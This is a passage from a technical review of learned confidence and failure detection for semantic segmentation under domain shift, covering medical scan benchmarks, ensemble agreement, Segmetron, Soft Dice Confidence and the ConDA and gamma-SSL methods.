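These experiments support the mechanism, but none of them measured how often a segmentation network and its confidence network fail on the same pixels. Fine-tuning a copy of the encoder may not help, because source images without cows don't train the copy to distinguish cows from people. Gollakota and colleagues instead suggest using information from outside the classifier, such as features from a separately trained foundation model or a doctor's observations.

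### The network has learned cues tied to common source errors

Many segmentation errors in source images lie along class boundaries. A confidence network can therefore do well on these images by giving low scores near boundaries, without learning much about other errors. The next table uses hypothetical numbers to show what could happen to a rule that flags every pixel near a boundary.

| | Source | Target |
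|---|---|---|
| Error rate near boundaries (10% of pixels) | 40% | 40% |
| Error rate elsewhere (90% of pixels) | 1% | 20% |
| Overall error rate | 4.9% | 22% |
| Share of errors flagged | 82% | 18% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The rule is as accurate near boundaries as before, but it now misses most errors, and its ranking is little better than chance. Unlike in feature collapse, the features might still contain evidence of the new errors. If so, a network trained on more varied errors could learn to use it.

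Evidence for this explanation in segmentation is indirect. *DEUP*, by Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), trains an error predictor with squared loss on examples that the main model hasn't seen. In experiments where the main model kept acquiring new training data, the predictor couldn't make reliable estimates from the input alone. It also needed information such as how close the input was to the training data and how much several models disagreed about it. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) found that ObsNet, a network that detects segmentation faults, got better at detecting unfamiliar objects after training on generated images with outliers. Evidently, it hadn't learned some useful cues from its usual training. But neither experiment tested whether a confidence network relies on boundaries.

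Such a shortcut is clearer in language models that write code. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a program was correct. Probes are small classifiers that use a model's internal features, much as a confidence head does. For the model Qwen3-Coder, a probe applied before the model had written any code had an AUROC of 0.891, and one applied afterwards had 0.895. Among programs for the same problem, the values were only 0.514 and 0.620, so the probes had mostly learned which problems the model tends to fail. When the test language differed from the training language, the trained predictors' lead over the model's own confidence shrank to about 0.05 for Qwen3-Coder and disappeared for a second model, gpt-oss.

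A shift doesn't always erase the advantage of a learned predictor. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested frozen probes on six language models that had to keep track of which facts belonged together in a text. The probes beat the models' own confidence on all six under each of three shifts, such as unfamiliar vocabulary. They kept their lead on five under a combination of two shifts.

### More errors get through even if detection is equally good

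The accepted output can get worse even if none of these four failures occurs. Suppose a rule flags 80% of wrong pixels and 10% of correct pixels in both domains. The table shows the results for 1,000 pixels from each domain.

| | Source, 5% errors | Target, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pixels flagged | 40 of 50 | 240 of 300 |
| Correct pixels flagged | 95 of 950 | 70 of 700 |
| Pixels accepted | 865 | 690 |
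| Wrong pixels accepted | 10 | 60 |
| Error rate among accepted pixels | 1.2% | 8.7% |

The rule separates wrong pixels from correct ones equally well in both domains, so its AUROC is the same. But the error rate among accepted pixels is about 7.5 times higher in the target. To bring that rate back to 1.2% without flagging more than 10% of the correct pixels, the rule would have to flag about 97.5% of the wrong ones.

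A reviewer who checks only flagged pixels could easily think the flags are more useful on the target images, even though more errors go unflagged there. In the source images, 40 of the 135 flagged pixels are wrong, or 30%. In the target images, 240 of 310 are wrong, or 77%.

*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) found that in two variants of its method, nearly all features usually collapsed onto those of a single class, road. Segmentation accuracy fell sharply, even where AUROC and average precision for detecting errors looked acceptable.

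### What unlabelled target images can't show

A user without target labels can see what share of pixels the rule flags. In the example, that share rises from 13.5% on source images to 31% on target images. Two assumptions about the shift imply very different error rates.

| Assumption | Flagged pixels that are wrong | Accepted pixels that are wrong | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and accepted pixels are wrong as often as before | 30% | 1.2% | 10% |
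| The rule flags the same shares of wrong and correct pixels as before | 77% | 8.7% | 30% |

Both assumptions fit the source labels and the share of flagged target pixels exactly. More unlabelled images would make the 31% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which assumption is right.

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift leave one possible relation between target images and labels. This holds even for someone who knows the full distributions of labelled source images and unlabelled target images.

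The proof starts from two relations between images and labels that both fit everything known but disagree on some images. One can construct a classifier that, on each of those images, predicts the label less likely under the first relation than under the second. Its error rate is higher if the first relation is true. The available data are the same either way, so no method can give the right error rate in both cases. This rules out a method that works for every classifier, but a particular classifier could have the same error rate under both relations.

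Garg and colleagues illustrate the limit with two kinds of shift. Covariate shift makes some images more common without changing the label probabilities for any given image. Under label shift, some classes become more common, but the mix of images within each class stays the same. In their example, the two shifts produce identical unlabelled data but different error rates, so a method that estimates the error rate correctly under one shift must get it wrong under the other. The table above has the same structure, with "wrong" and "correct" in place of the classes.

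Estimates from unlabelled images can still be accurate if their assumptions roughly hold. Garg and colleagues' own method, Average Thresholded Confidence, sets a threshold so that the share of source images scoring below it equals the source error rate. It then uses the share of target images below that threshold to estimate the target error rate. With entropy as the score and after temperature scaling, the estimate was off by an average of 0.80 percentage points on natural shifts of ImageNet, but by 11.39 points on Living-17 with new subclasses. The unlabelled images alone wouldn't have revealed this difference in accuracy.

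Methods that adapt a confidence network to unlabelled images also depend on assumptions. ConDA, for instance, trains the network to produce similar confidence maps in both domains, although a correct map for a target with six times as many errors as the source should look different.

In the example, a few labels can show which assumption holds. Among 20 flagged target pixels from different images, about 6 would be wrong under the first assumption and about 15 under the second. Using accepted pixels instead would require many more labels, because few of them are wrong under either assumption.

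## Does learned confidence still find errors on a new domain?

Tests on labelled target images differ in whether the confidence comes from a separately trained network or from the segmentation network itself, and in whether they score single pixels or whole images.

### A benchmark of medical scans

Zenk and colleagues compared failure detection methods on five collections of 3D scans and one set of 2D brain slices (preprint, 2024; *Medical Image Analysis*, 2025). Zenk's doctoral thesis, *Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Algorithms in the Context of Federated Data* (2025), gives fuller results and adds three datasets.

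| Dataset | Training scans | Familiar test scans | Shifted test scans | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain slices (MRI) | 939 | 313 | 1,252 | Artificial distortions |
| Brain tumour (MRI) | 235 | 50 | 50 | More low-grade tumours |
| Heart (MRI) | 190 | 60 | 390 | New scanner manufacturers |
| Kidney tumour (CT) | 367 | 122 | 0 | None |
| COVID-19 lesions (CT) | 160 | 39 | 70 | New institutions |
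| Prostate (MRI) | 26 | 6 | 86 | New institutions |

The segmenters were U-Nets, a type of convolutional network common in medical imaging. For each dataset, the researchers trained five networks from different random starting points on each of five splits of the training data. The kidney dataset has no deliberate domain shift, but it contains enough hard cases to test failure detection.

Every method in the benchmark gives one confidence score per scan. Two of them learn to estimate the Dice score from examples of good and bad masks. The first, quality regression, is a separate network that takes the scan and the mask as input. The researchers trained it on masks that the segmenters produced for held-out training scans, and randomly shifted or distorted some of them to cover a wider range of quality. The second, a regression forest, averages many decision trees and uses only five numbers: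 the mean confidence in the predicted foreground, background and boundary, the size of the foreground, and the number of separate pieces in the mask.

Three simpler scores summarise the entropy of the segmenter's output: its mean over the whole scan, its mean away from boundaries, and its value in the least confident patch. Ensemble agreement is the average Dice score over the ten pairs of masks from five segmenters, and does not use their probabilities.

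The last two methods detect unusual scans or masks. One uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the segmenter's features for a scan are from its features for the training scans, adjusting for how much each feature normally varies. The other trains a network called a variational autoencoder to compress and rebuild correct masks, then gives low confidence to masks that the network rebuilds badly.

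### Ensemble agreement came first, and learned regression was uneven

The table gives each method's AURC (lower is better), with 1 minus the Dice score as the risk and all values multiplied by 100. The first row gives the value for a random order, calculated from the ensemble's mean Dice scores. All methods scored the ensemble's masks except feature distance, which scored those of a single network.

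| Confidence score | Brain slices | Brain tumour | Heart | Kidney | COVID-19 | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (approximate) | 15.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 38.9 |
| Mean confidence | 8.9 | 16.6 | 13.8 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 23.4 |
| Mean away from boundaries | 9.1 | 13.6 | 12.5 | 13.7 | 30.3 | 23.4 |
| Least confident patch | 8.4 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 35.3 | 23.3 |
| Regression forest | 7.9 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 25.4 | 36.5 |
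| Quality regression | 9.6 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 9.1 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| Ensemble agreement | 7.6 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 8.4 | 24.0 | 23.0 |
| Feature distance | 13.3 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 28.5 | 33.7 |
| Mask autoencoder | 12.0 | 22.5 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 37.4 | 25.8 |

Ensemble agreement had the lowest AURC on all six datasets. Its lead on the prostate scans was only 0.3, less than the variation between training splits, but on the COVID-19 scans it beat mean confidence by 9.1 points. It also came first on the three datasets that the thesis adds: heart ultrasound, retinal cross-sections and photographs of the optic disc. Zenk thinks the ultrasound dataset has too few failures and the retinal dataset is too small for a reliable comparison, so the optic disc photographs are the strongest of the three tests.

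Quality regression ranked second of the eight methods on brain tumours and kidneys, fourth on hearts and COVID-19 lesions, and sixth on brain slices and prostates. It did best where the test scans had no deliberate shift or where the shift only changed the mix of tumour types already present in training. Its AURC was 39% below that of a random order on kidneys, but only 18% below on COVID-19 lesions and 22% below on prostates, the two datasets with new institutions.

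The prostate result may be due as much to the small training set as to the shift. Zenk tested the effect of training set size using the heart scans, repeatedly halving the number of training scans from 152 to 8. With eight, quality regression and the regression forest both did worse than the mean confidence of a single network, while ensemble agreement stayed close to the best possible order.

A shortage of scans explains the COVID-19 result less well, because the regression forest learned from the same 160 training scans and still had a better AURC than quality regression (25.4 compared with 29.8). A likely explanation is that the forest's five summary numbers changed less between institutions than the image features learned by the regression network. The institutions may also have outlined lesions differently, in which case some of the measured errors would be differences in labelling.

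The benchmark may understate what quality regression can do, because Zenk and colleagues didn't balance the training masks by quality, whereas Qiu and colleagues did for QCResUNet. But its test masks, unlike QCResUNet's, all came from the segmenters being checked, so the errors are closer to those a hospital would see.

The AURC values also pool familiar and shifted scans. Because the shifted scans usually have worse masks, a score that only recognised them would get some credit for detecting failures. A hospital whose scans all come from the target domain needs a score that ranks those scans correctly against each other, which the pooled values don't measure separately.

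### Why agreement may survive a shift

Quality regression learns from source scans how image features relate to mask quality, and that relation may not hold after a domain shift. Ensemble agreement relies on the segmenters making different mistakes, not on a learned relation of this kind. Networks that start from different random weights learn to give similar answers on the training scans, but training doesn't force them to agree on very different scans.

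The method fails when the networks share their mistakes. Suppose there are two classes and each of two networks mislabels a given pixel with probability e. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that they disagree is

2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

If two predictions for a scan each have an error rate of 5% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 4.8% of pixels. On a second scan, where the error rate is 30% and the correlation is 0.9, they disagree on 4.2%. Judged by disagreement, the second scan looks slightly more reliable, even though it has six times as many errors.

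The next table shows one failure from each dataset, which Zenk chose to illustrate how the ensembles behave.

| Failed scan | True Dice | Ensemble agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Brain slice | 39.8% | 43.3% |
| Brain tumour | 70.0% | 75.6% |
| Heart | 70.9% | 78.7% |
| Kidney tumour | 38.2% | 92.2% |
| COVID-19 lesions | 39.3% | 74.8% |
| Prostate | 3.7% | 16.8% |

Some prostate scans used a receiver coil in the rectum, which none of the training scans did. The coil changed the images so much that the five networks produced very different masks, and their low agreement revealed the failure. On the kidney scan, all five networks marked masses outside the kidneys and an extra kidney. They agreed so closely that a threshold on agreement would almost certainly have accepted the mask.

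Training the networks on the same scans with the same architecture probably makes shared mistakes more likely. The kidney failure also happened without a deliberate shift, so the method's main weakness isn't limited to new domains.

Measuring agreement across a five-network ensemble takes five times as much training as using a single network, and every new scan must pass through all five. Averaging the five networks also raised the mean Dice score on the prostate scans by 4.5 percentage points, although it made almost no difference on the heart scans. An option that takes less computation is to train one network with dropout and compare the masks from several random passes. In a comparison over three training splits, this gave an AURC of 12.9 on hearts and 8.8 on kidneys, compared with 12.0 and 8.3 for the ensemble.

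Whether ensembles or dropout work better isn't settled. Zenk notes that an earlier study of brain tumours found dropout better, possibly because of differences in the segmenters, the test scans or the dropout settings. The advantage of agreement over the other scores is more stable, since it still ranked first with larger versions of the U-Net and when risk was measured by the distance between outlines instead of by Dice.

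### The type and severity of the shift

A stronger shift doesn't always make errors harder to find. The table gives the rank correlation between each confidence score and the true Dice score, using values from Zenk's thesis. A value of 1 means the confidence score ranks all the scans correctly, and 0 means it gives no useful ranking.

| Dataset and shift | Mean confidence | Quality regression | Ensemble agreement |
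|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney: none | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Brain tumour: more low-grade tumours | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Brain slices: artificial distortions | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Heart: new scanner manufacturers | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| COVID-19: new institutions | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Prostate: new institutions | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

Mean confidence was useless on the kidney scans, which had no deliberate shift and an average Dice score of 0.85. On the prostate scans, where the average Dice score was 0.61, it was nearly as good as ensemble agreement. This is probably because an unfamiliar coil or scanner changes the whole image and lowers confidence across much of it. A false mass beside a kidney affects only a small part of the scan, and the networks may still be confident about it.

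Quality regression showed almost the opposite pattern. It was much better than mean confidence on kidneys and brain tumours, where the test scans resembled the training scans or differed mainly in the type of tumour. It was worse on prostates and distorted slices, where the images looked different. The two were equal on the heart scans, which came from new scanners but showed familiar anatomy.

Six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the shift from the effects of the organ, the number of training scans and the quality of the labels. The prostate and COVID-19 datasets both came from new institutions, yet the rank correlation of mean confidence was 0.79 on one and 0.25 on the other. Knowing that scans come from a new institution is therefore not enough to predict how well a score will work. How the images changed, and whether the change affected the whole scan or only part of it,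 seems to matter more.

Deliberately altered inputs can also distort uncertainty estimates.

### Object size and class

Large errors aren't necessarily easier to detect, because when five networks add the same large false region, their masks overlap more. Suppose an organ covers 100 voxels and every network marks the organ and the same 100 voxels beside it. Their agreement is perfect, but the true Dice score is 0.67. If each network instead added a different 100 voxels, the true Dice score would still be 0.67, but their agreement would fall to 0.5.

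The COVID-19 failure in the earlier table follows the same pattern. The networks found roughly the right places and agreed fairly well on the extent of the largest lesion, but that extent differed from the labels. Since the largest lesion contains most of the voxels, it kept the agreement high. In small structures, by contrast, even slight differences in outline lower the agreement, so Geißler and colleagues controlled for volume.

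In scans with several classes, the score is the average agreement over the classes, so disagreement about one class can trigger a warning while errors in another go unnoticed. In the heart example, the networks disagreed mainly about the right ventricle. They also consistently missed heart muscle in some places and marked it where there was none in others. The disagreement about the ventricle lowered the score for the whole scan, which helps a user who only has to accept or reject it. But a map of where the networks disagreed would have directed a reviewer to the ventricle and away from the errors in the muscle.

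### Detecting the shift instead of the errors

The ranking of the methods changed completely when Zenk and colleagues used each method's score to separate shifted scans from familiar ones. Feature distance, one of the weaker methods for finding bad masks, was the best at this task on most datasets. This fits their distinction between OOD detection and failure detection.

*Segmetron* (Bohoran, Parke and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble to detect domain shift. It trains five copies of a trained segmenter to match the labels on the original training scans while disagreeing with the original segmenter on one new scan. If the new scan resembles the training scans, the copies can't disagree much without also getting the training scans wrong. They can disagree more on a scan that differs, because the training data constrain them less there.

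To set the threshold, Bohoran and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times on familiar scans. Segmetron reports a shift if the copies disagree with the original on more pixels than in 95% of those trials. In the aorta test, each patient's recording had about two million pixels. As the number of copies grew, disagreement rose from 32,486 to 93,942 pixels on shifted recordings, but only from 6,870 to 8,292 on familiar ones.

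The table shows how often several methods detected a shift using a single patient's scan, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The first task was to segment the aorta, and the shifted scans differed in scanner hardware and in the patients' blood flow and demographics. The second was to segment three parts of the heart, and the shifted scans came from different types of MRI sequence.

| Method | Aorta | Heart |
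|---|---|---|
| Segmetron | 100% | 100% |
| Feature distance | 95% | 95% |
| Soft Dice Confidence | 89% | – |
| Energy score | 0% | 100% |
| Mutual information | 0% | 59% |
| Entropy | 0% | 17% |
| Maximum class probability (MCP) | 0% | 11% |

The poor results for entropy and MCP show that the segmenter's confidence can change very little even when a shift makes it fail. Mutual information separated volunteers from patients perfectly in van Lente and colleagues' radiotherapy study, but here it missed every shifted aorta scan and two fifths of the heart scans. Its success in one hospital is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another. Bohoran and colleagues report that the uncertainty scores needed at least 50 scans to detect the aorta shift reliably.

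Segmetron's perfect result doesn't show that it can find errors, because the test contained no shifted scans with good masks that it should have accepted. The researchers had collected the shifted aorta scans because the segmenter failed on them. The paper states that ensembles make rejection more robust under shift, but these experiments test only the detection of shift. Segmetron also has to train new networks for every scan or batch it checks, which takes far more computation than running an existing ensemble.

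### When the order is right but the scores are wrong

Ensemble agreement usually overestimated the true Dice score, most clearly on the COVID-19 scans, but its rank correlation with Dice there was still 0.71. A user could send the scans with the lowest agreement for review and catch many of the worst masks, but couldn't assume that an agreement score of 0.75 means a Dice score near 0.75.

A fixed uncertainty threshold can fail on a new domain even if uncertainty ranks the masks perfectly by quality. Suppose the Dice score equals 1 − u on source scans and 1 − 2u on target scans, where u is the uncertainty. Uncertainty and Dice are perfectly correlated in both domains, but accepting masks with u ≤ 0.2 guarantees a Dice score of at least 0.8 on source scans and only 0.6 on target scans.

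A test on real scans found something similar. Researchers trained an optic disc segmenter without glaucoma patients and a brain tumour segmenter without low-grade tumours, then used the excluded patients as a new domain. They compared uncertainty from single networks, ensembles and dropout with each image's Dice score. The masks got slightly worse, but the correlation between uncertainty and Dice didn't change. Quality checks based on that correlation still failed in some cases, largely because the same uncertainty corresponded to different Dice scores in different datasets. Both shifts were mild, so the correlation may not be as stable with a new scanner or type of scan.

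*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, already warned that a chosen rejection rate is hard to maintain after a shift. Less is known about networks trained partly on unlabelled images. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that earlier studies of reliability in segmentation left them out.

Some scores try to recover the order of whole images from the segmenter's probabilities, without training anything new. Soft Dice Confidence compares the predicted mask with the probabilities that produced it. For a single foreground class, it is

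2 Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ (pᵢ + yᵢ)

where pᵢ is the foreground probability of pixel i, and yᵢ is 1 if the mask includes that pixel and 0 if it doesn't. If a mask has 100 pixels with a probability of 0.9 each, and the probabilities outside it add up to 10, the score is 180/200, or 0.9. Unlike mean confidence, it hardly changes when the image contains more confidently labelled background.

Borges (2024), in *Soft Dice Confidence*, proves that the score of that name is close to the best possible estimate of the Dice score if the pixel probabilities are correct. After a shift they often aren't. A false region with a probability of 0.99 everywhere raises the score instead of lowering it. The evidence for using the score on a new domain therefore comes from experiments, which covered six medical tasks and included out-of-distribution scans. *Selective Prediction for Semantic Segmentation under Distribution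 Shift*, a 2024 workshop paper, also tested an image-level score computed from a trained segmenter, on three medical tasks. It concludes that using such scores reduces the harm from a shift and takes few extra resources. Neither result concerns confidence learned by a separate network or shows which pixels are wrong.

In the aorta test above, Soft Dice Confidence detected 89% of the shifted scans and averaged MCP detected none. The way pixel scores are combined can therefore greatly affect detection, even when the scores come from the segmenter itself.

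### Evidence from image classification

Experiments on whole-image classifiers also show that ranking and calibration can respond differently to a shift. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tested a score that divides the largest logit by a measure of the logits' overall size. The researchers tuned it on 5,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and kept MCP for classifiers that didn't benefit. The score improved ranking over MCP about as much on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs with the same classes, as on ImageNet. ImageNetV2 closely resembles ImageNet, so this is evidence only for mild shifts.

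Improving calibration can also make errors harder to find. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many popular calibration methods made a classifier's confidence scores for correct and incorrect predictions overlap more. These methods often corrected overconfidence by bringing average confidence closer to accuracy, which can be done without separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. Methods for detecting unfamiliar objects tended to lower the confidence of correct predictions, which had a similar effect.

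Zhu and colleagues got better results by training the classifier to reach a flat minimum, a set of weights for which small changes barely affect the loss. This lowered confidence on errors while keeping it high on correct predictions, and they report that it also improved error detection under covariate shift. The confidence still came from the classifier itself, so this method may be a better baseline for evaluating a separate confidence network, but the result doesn't show whether such a network transfers to a new domain.

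### Street scenes

De Jorge and colleagues tested how well segmenters' own pixel-level confidence ranks their errors on street scenes. On Cityscapes, where the networks had trained, recent architectures ranked their errors worse than an older ResNet did. As the shift grew stronger, the recent architectures became better at it than the ResNet. Choosing a segmenter by how well it detects its errors on source images could therefore lead to the wrong choice for fog or snow.

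The network that sets a temperature for each pixel also helped to rank errors, unlike many of the calibration methods that Zhu and colleagues tested on classifiers. This may be because the network treats pixels differently depending on the content of the image.

Better segmenters may improve reliability more than better confidence scores do. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that received nearly 100 entries. It tested networks' accuracy and calibration on degraded street images, and their ability to detect objects absent from training. The organisers concluded that simple architectures and pre-training on very large image collections were important for good results.

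The winning entry for networks trained only on Cityscapes fits that conclusion. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) added a simple segmentation decoder to DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on a large and varied set of images, and fine-tuned the whole network on Cityscapes. This network clearly outperformed more specialised ones.

An encoder trained on a wider range of images may keep more of the information that distinguishes a cow from a pedestrian, which could help a confidence network that uses its features. But the challenge rewarded accuracy as well as calibration, so a high score doesn't show how much of the gain came from better confidence. Fine-tuning on Cityscapes could also remove some of that information, because the 19 classes don't require it.

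### Error maps from a separate network

These benchmarks do not show whether a separate network such as ConfidNet still marks the right pixels on a new domain. Zenk and colleagues tested a separate network only for scoring whole scans, and the pixel-level confidence that de Jorge and colleagues tested came from the segmenter itself. QCResUNet provides more direct evidence. Its error maps overlapped less with the true errors on both external datasets, even though its whole-scan scores held up on one of them. For street scenes, ConDA's results include the accuracy of the pseudo-labels it selects on target images, but it also trains on unlabelled images from that domain.

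The weak result for quality regression on prostates may not carry over to a network that scores every voxel. A whole-scan network gets only one Dice target from each mask, while a voxel-level network gets millions of right-or-wrong labels. But those labels all come from the same 26 training scans, none of which contains the coil that caused some of the worst failures. The extra labels would help the network learn the source errors in greater detail without showing it what a scan with a coil looks like.

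## Can unlabelled target images repair the confidence map?

A hospital can collect scans made with its own coil, and a car can record foggy roads, long before anyone labels the images. These images contain features that the source training data lacks, but they don't show which predictions are wrong. A method that learns confidence from them therefore needs a substitute for the missing error map. ConDA assumes that confidence maps should look alike in the source and target domains. γ-SSL assumes that a prediction is probably right if it stays the same when the image's appearance changes.

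### How ConDA trains on both domains

ConDA starts from a segmentation network that has itself trained on both domains. In most of the experiments, this network comes from AdvEnt, a method that trains on labelled source images and also pushes the entropy maps of target predictions to resemble those of source predictions. Corbière and colleagues freeze the network and train a confidence head on its features. The training has three parts:

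1. **Regression on source images.** The head learns to estimate true class probability (TCP), as in ConfidNet. For N source images, the loss is

   L_conf = (1/N) Σ ‖C(x) − TCP(x)‖²

   where C(x) is the confidence map for image x, and the squared bars add up the squared differences over all pixels.

2. **Training a discriminator.** Another network, D, receives a confidence map without the image and outputs the probability that the map belongs to a source image. Its loss is

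   L_D = − mean over source images of log D(C(x)) − mean over target images of log(1 − D(C(x)))

3. **Training the head against the discriminator.** The head minimises

   L_C = L_conf − λ × mean over target images of log D(C(x))

   with λ set to 0.001. If D gives a target map a 10% probability of being a source map, the second term is 2.3λ. At 50%, where D can no longer tell the domains apart, it is 0.69λ. The head can therefore reduce its loss by making its target maps look more like source maps.

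The discriminator and the head take turns training. The regression loss needs labels, so the adversarial term is the head's only training signal on target images.

### From confident pixels to pseudo-labels

Corbière and colleagues designed ConDA for self-training, in which a network's own predictions on unlabelled images become training labels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a segmentation network with an adaptation method such as AdvEnt.
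2. Train the confidence head and apply it to the target training images. Each pixel with a confidence above a threshold keeps its predicted class as a pseudo-label, and all other pixels stay blank.
3. Train a new segmentation network with the same adaptation method, adding the pseudo-labels as if they were true labels.
4. Optionally, repeat from step 2 with the new network.

A new network trained on wrong pseudo-labels learns the old network's mistakes. Corbière's thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, indicates roughly how much this lowers accuracy. An earlier method that kept 70% of its pseudo-labels reached a mean intersection over union (mIoU, averaged over all classes) of about 48%. The same quantity of true labels gave 63%, and training on source images alone gave 34%.

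### What ConDA gained

The main test used 24,966 labelled GTA5 images as the source and 2,975 unlabelled Cityscapes images as the target. The table shows the mIoU of the retrained segmentation network on 500 other Cityscapes images. The table combines results from Corbière and colleagues' ablation with two baselines from the thesis.

| How the pseudo-labels were selected | mIoU |
|---|---|
| No self-training (AdvEnt) | 45.5% |
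| MCP | 49.0% |
| Plain ConfidNet | 47.6% |
| ConfidNet with the multi-scale head | 48.5% |
| ConfidNet with the adversarial loss | 49.0% |
| ConDA (both) | 49.9% |

Most of the improvement over AdvEnt came from self-training, since pseudo-labels selected with MCP already gave 49.0%. Some may have come from source images restyled to resemble the target, which the thesis used in some experiments. Plain ConfidNet, which learned confidence only from source images, did worse than MCP. This comparison is less reliable than the ablation because the two results come from separate tables, but it is consistent with the concern that learned confidence transfers poorly. ConfidNet matched MCP only with the adversarial loss, and beat it only when the larger head was added too.

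The ablation's table and text are inconsistent. In the table, the adversarial loss adds 1.4 points to the multi-scale head, and the multi-scale head adds 0.9 points to the adversarial version. The text gives these gains as 0.8 and 0.3, which would put ConDA at 49.3% rather than the table's 49.9%. The main comparison also lists 49.9%, so the text is probably out of date. If 49.3% were correct, ConDA would lead MCP by only 0.3 points.

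The thesis repeats the comparison with other adaptation methods and datasets. SYNTHIA is another set of synthetic street scenes, and Mapillary is another set of real ones. DADA is an adaptation method that also uses depth information from the source images.

| Source, target and adaptation method | MCP | ConDA |
|---|---|---|
| GTA5 to Cityscapes, AdaptSegNet | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| GTA5 to Cityscapes, AdvEnt | 49.0% | 49.9% |
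| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes, AdvEnt | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| SYNTHIA to Mapillary, AdvEnt | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| SYNTHIA to Mapillary, DADA | 70.9% | 72.0% |

ConDA led in all five settings, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The table gives one value per setting and no spread between runs, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single gain. From SYNTHIA to Mapillary, self-training with ConDA's pseudo-labels improved on AdvEnt's initial mIoU of 65.2%, while self-training with pseudo-labels selected by MCP did not.

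These scores were the best available when Corbière and colleagues published them, but later methods score much higher. In *MIC* (2022), Hoyer, Dai and colleagues reported an mIoU of 75.9% from GTA5 to Cityscapes with a newer type of segmentation network trained to give consistent predictions when parts of target images are hidden. ConDA's results are therefore useful mainly for comparing ways to select pseudo-labels.

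### Why better segmentation is only indirect evidence

The mIoU after retraining measures a new segmentation network, which makes different errors from the old one. The confidence head was trained for the old network, so a confidence map for the new one would require training another head. The mIoU doesn't show how well that head would find errors.

Pseudo-labels also differ in how much they improve the network. One confidence map might select 100,000 pixels that are 98% correct but nearly all road and sky, while another selects 100,000 that are 94% correct and include many riders and traffic lights. The second selection contains more errors but could produce a higher mIoU, because mIoU gives each of the 19 classes equal weight. From AdvEnt to ConDA, the IoU for pavement rose from 33.1% to 56.9%, which alone adds about 1.3 points to the mIoU. The IoU for trains fell from 1.7% to zero, which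 lowers the mIoU by less than 0.1 points. A user who needs to know when the network has missed a train would see little of that failure in the mIoU.

Corbière and colleagues also compared ConDA with MCP more directly. Using the target training images' labels, which weren't used to train ConDA, they measured the share of selected pseudo-labels that were correct at each coverage level. ConDA's share was higher than MCP's at every level. This is in effect a risk-coverage comparison on the target domain.

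This is the best evidence that ConDA can rank errors after a shift, but the head had trained on these same images without labels, so the test doesn't cover new target images. The test also leaves out plain ConfidNet, so it can't show whether the adversarial loss improved the ranking. MCP may also have been an unusually weak baseline, because AdvEnt pushes the entropy of target predictions towards the lower values typical of source images, which can raise MCP on wrong pixels as well as correct ones.

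### What happens if the target has more errors?

In the earlier example, source images with 5% errors had a mean TCP of 0.90. If 30% of target pixels are wrong, and right and wrong pixels each keep the same average TCP as in the source images, the target mean is 0.70. If the adversarial loss made the source and target confidence maps indistinguishable, the target maps would also average 0.90, about 0.2 too high.

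A threshold from the source domain would then accept too many target pixels. If it accepts 90% of source pixels, it also accepts 90% of target pixels. Even with a perfect ranking, the rejected 10% could contain only a third of the target errors. The other two thirds would make up 22% of the accepted pixels. In the source domain, the same threshold could reject every error.

If alignment raises the scores without changing their order, they still separate correct pixels from wrong ones as well as before. For example, three correct pixels with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and two wrong ones with 0.4 and 0.2 might move to 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.60. The AUROC is still 1, and a user who accepts the highest-scoring 60% still gets only correct pixels. This may be why alignment can help select pseudo-labels even if it makes the scores poor estimates of TCP.

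But nothing in the loss requires the order to stay the same. The regression loss constrains scores for features that occur in source images. It has much less control over features that occur only in the target, so the head can most easily reduce the adversarial loss by raising the scores of those features. If the segmentation network also fails on unfamiliar features, alignment raises confidence on the errors in particular. The small λ doesn't rule this out, because no competing loss applies to the target maps, which are restrained mainly by the head's shared weights.

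Alignment can also hide differences between images. The discriminator receives one map at a time, so even the map of a badly segmented foggy image has to resemble an ordinary source map. Suppose two images of equal size have 5% and 40% errors, and within each image every wrong pixel has lower confidence than every correct one. If alignment gives both images the same distribution of scores, AUROC over their combined pixels falls from 1 to 0.91. Both images also have the same mean confidence, so the mean can't be used to tell which one needs review.

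Alignment is more reasonable if the domains differ in appearance but have similar error rates. Checking that requires target labels.

### Learning uncertainty from consistent predictions

In *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, Williams, De Martini and colleagues train the segmentation network itself to separate reliable pixels from unreliable ones. Their method, γ-SSL, has no separate confidence network and doesn't assume that segmentation errors are as rare in the target domain as in the source domain.

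The network turns each pixel into a feature vector and compares it with one prototype per class, which is the average of that class's feature vectors in labelled source images. It compares them using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The pixel gets the class of the most similar prototype, but if that similarity is below a threshold γ, the network flags the pixel as uncertain.

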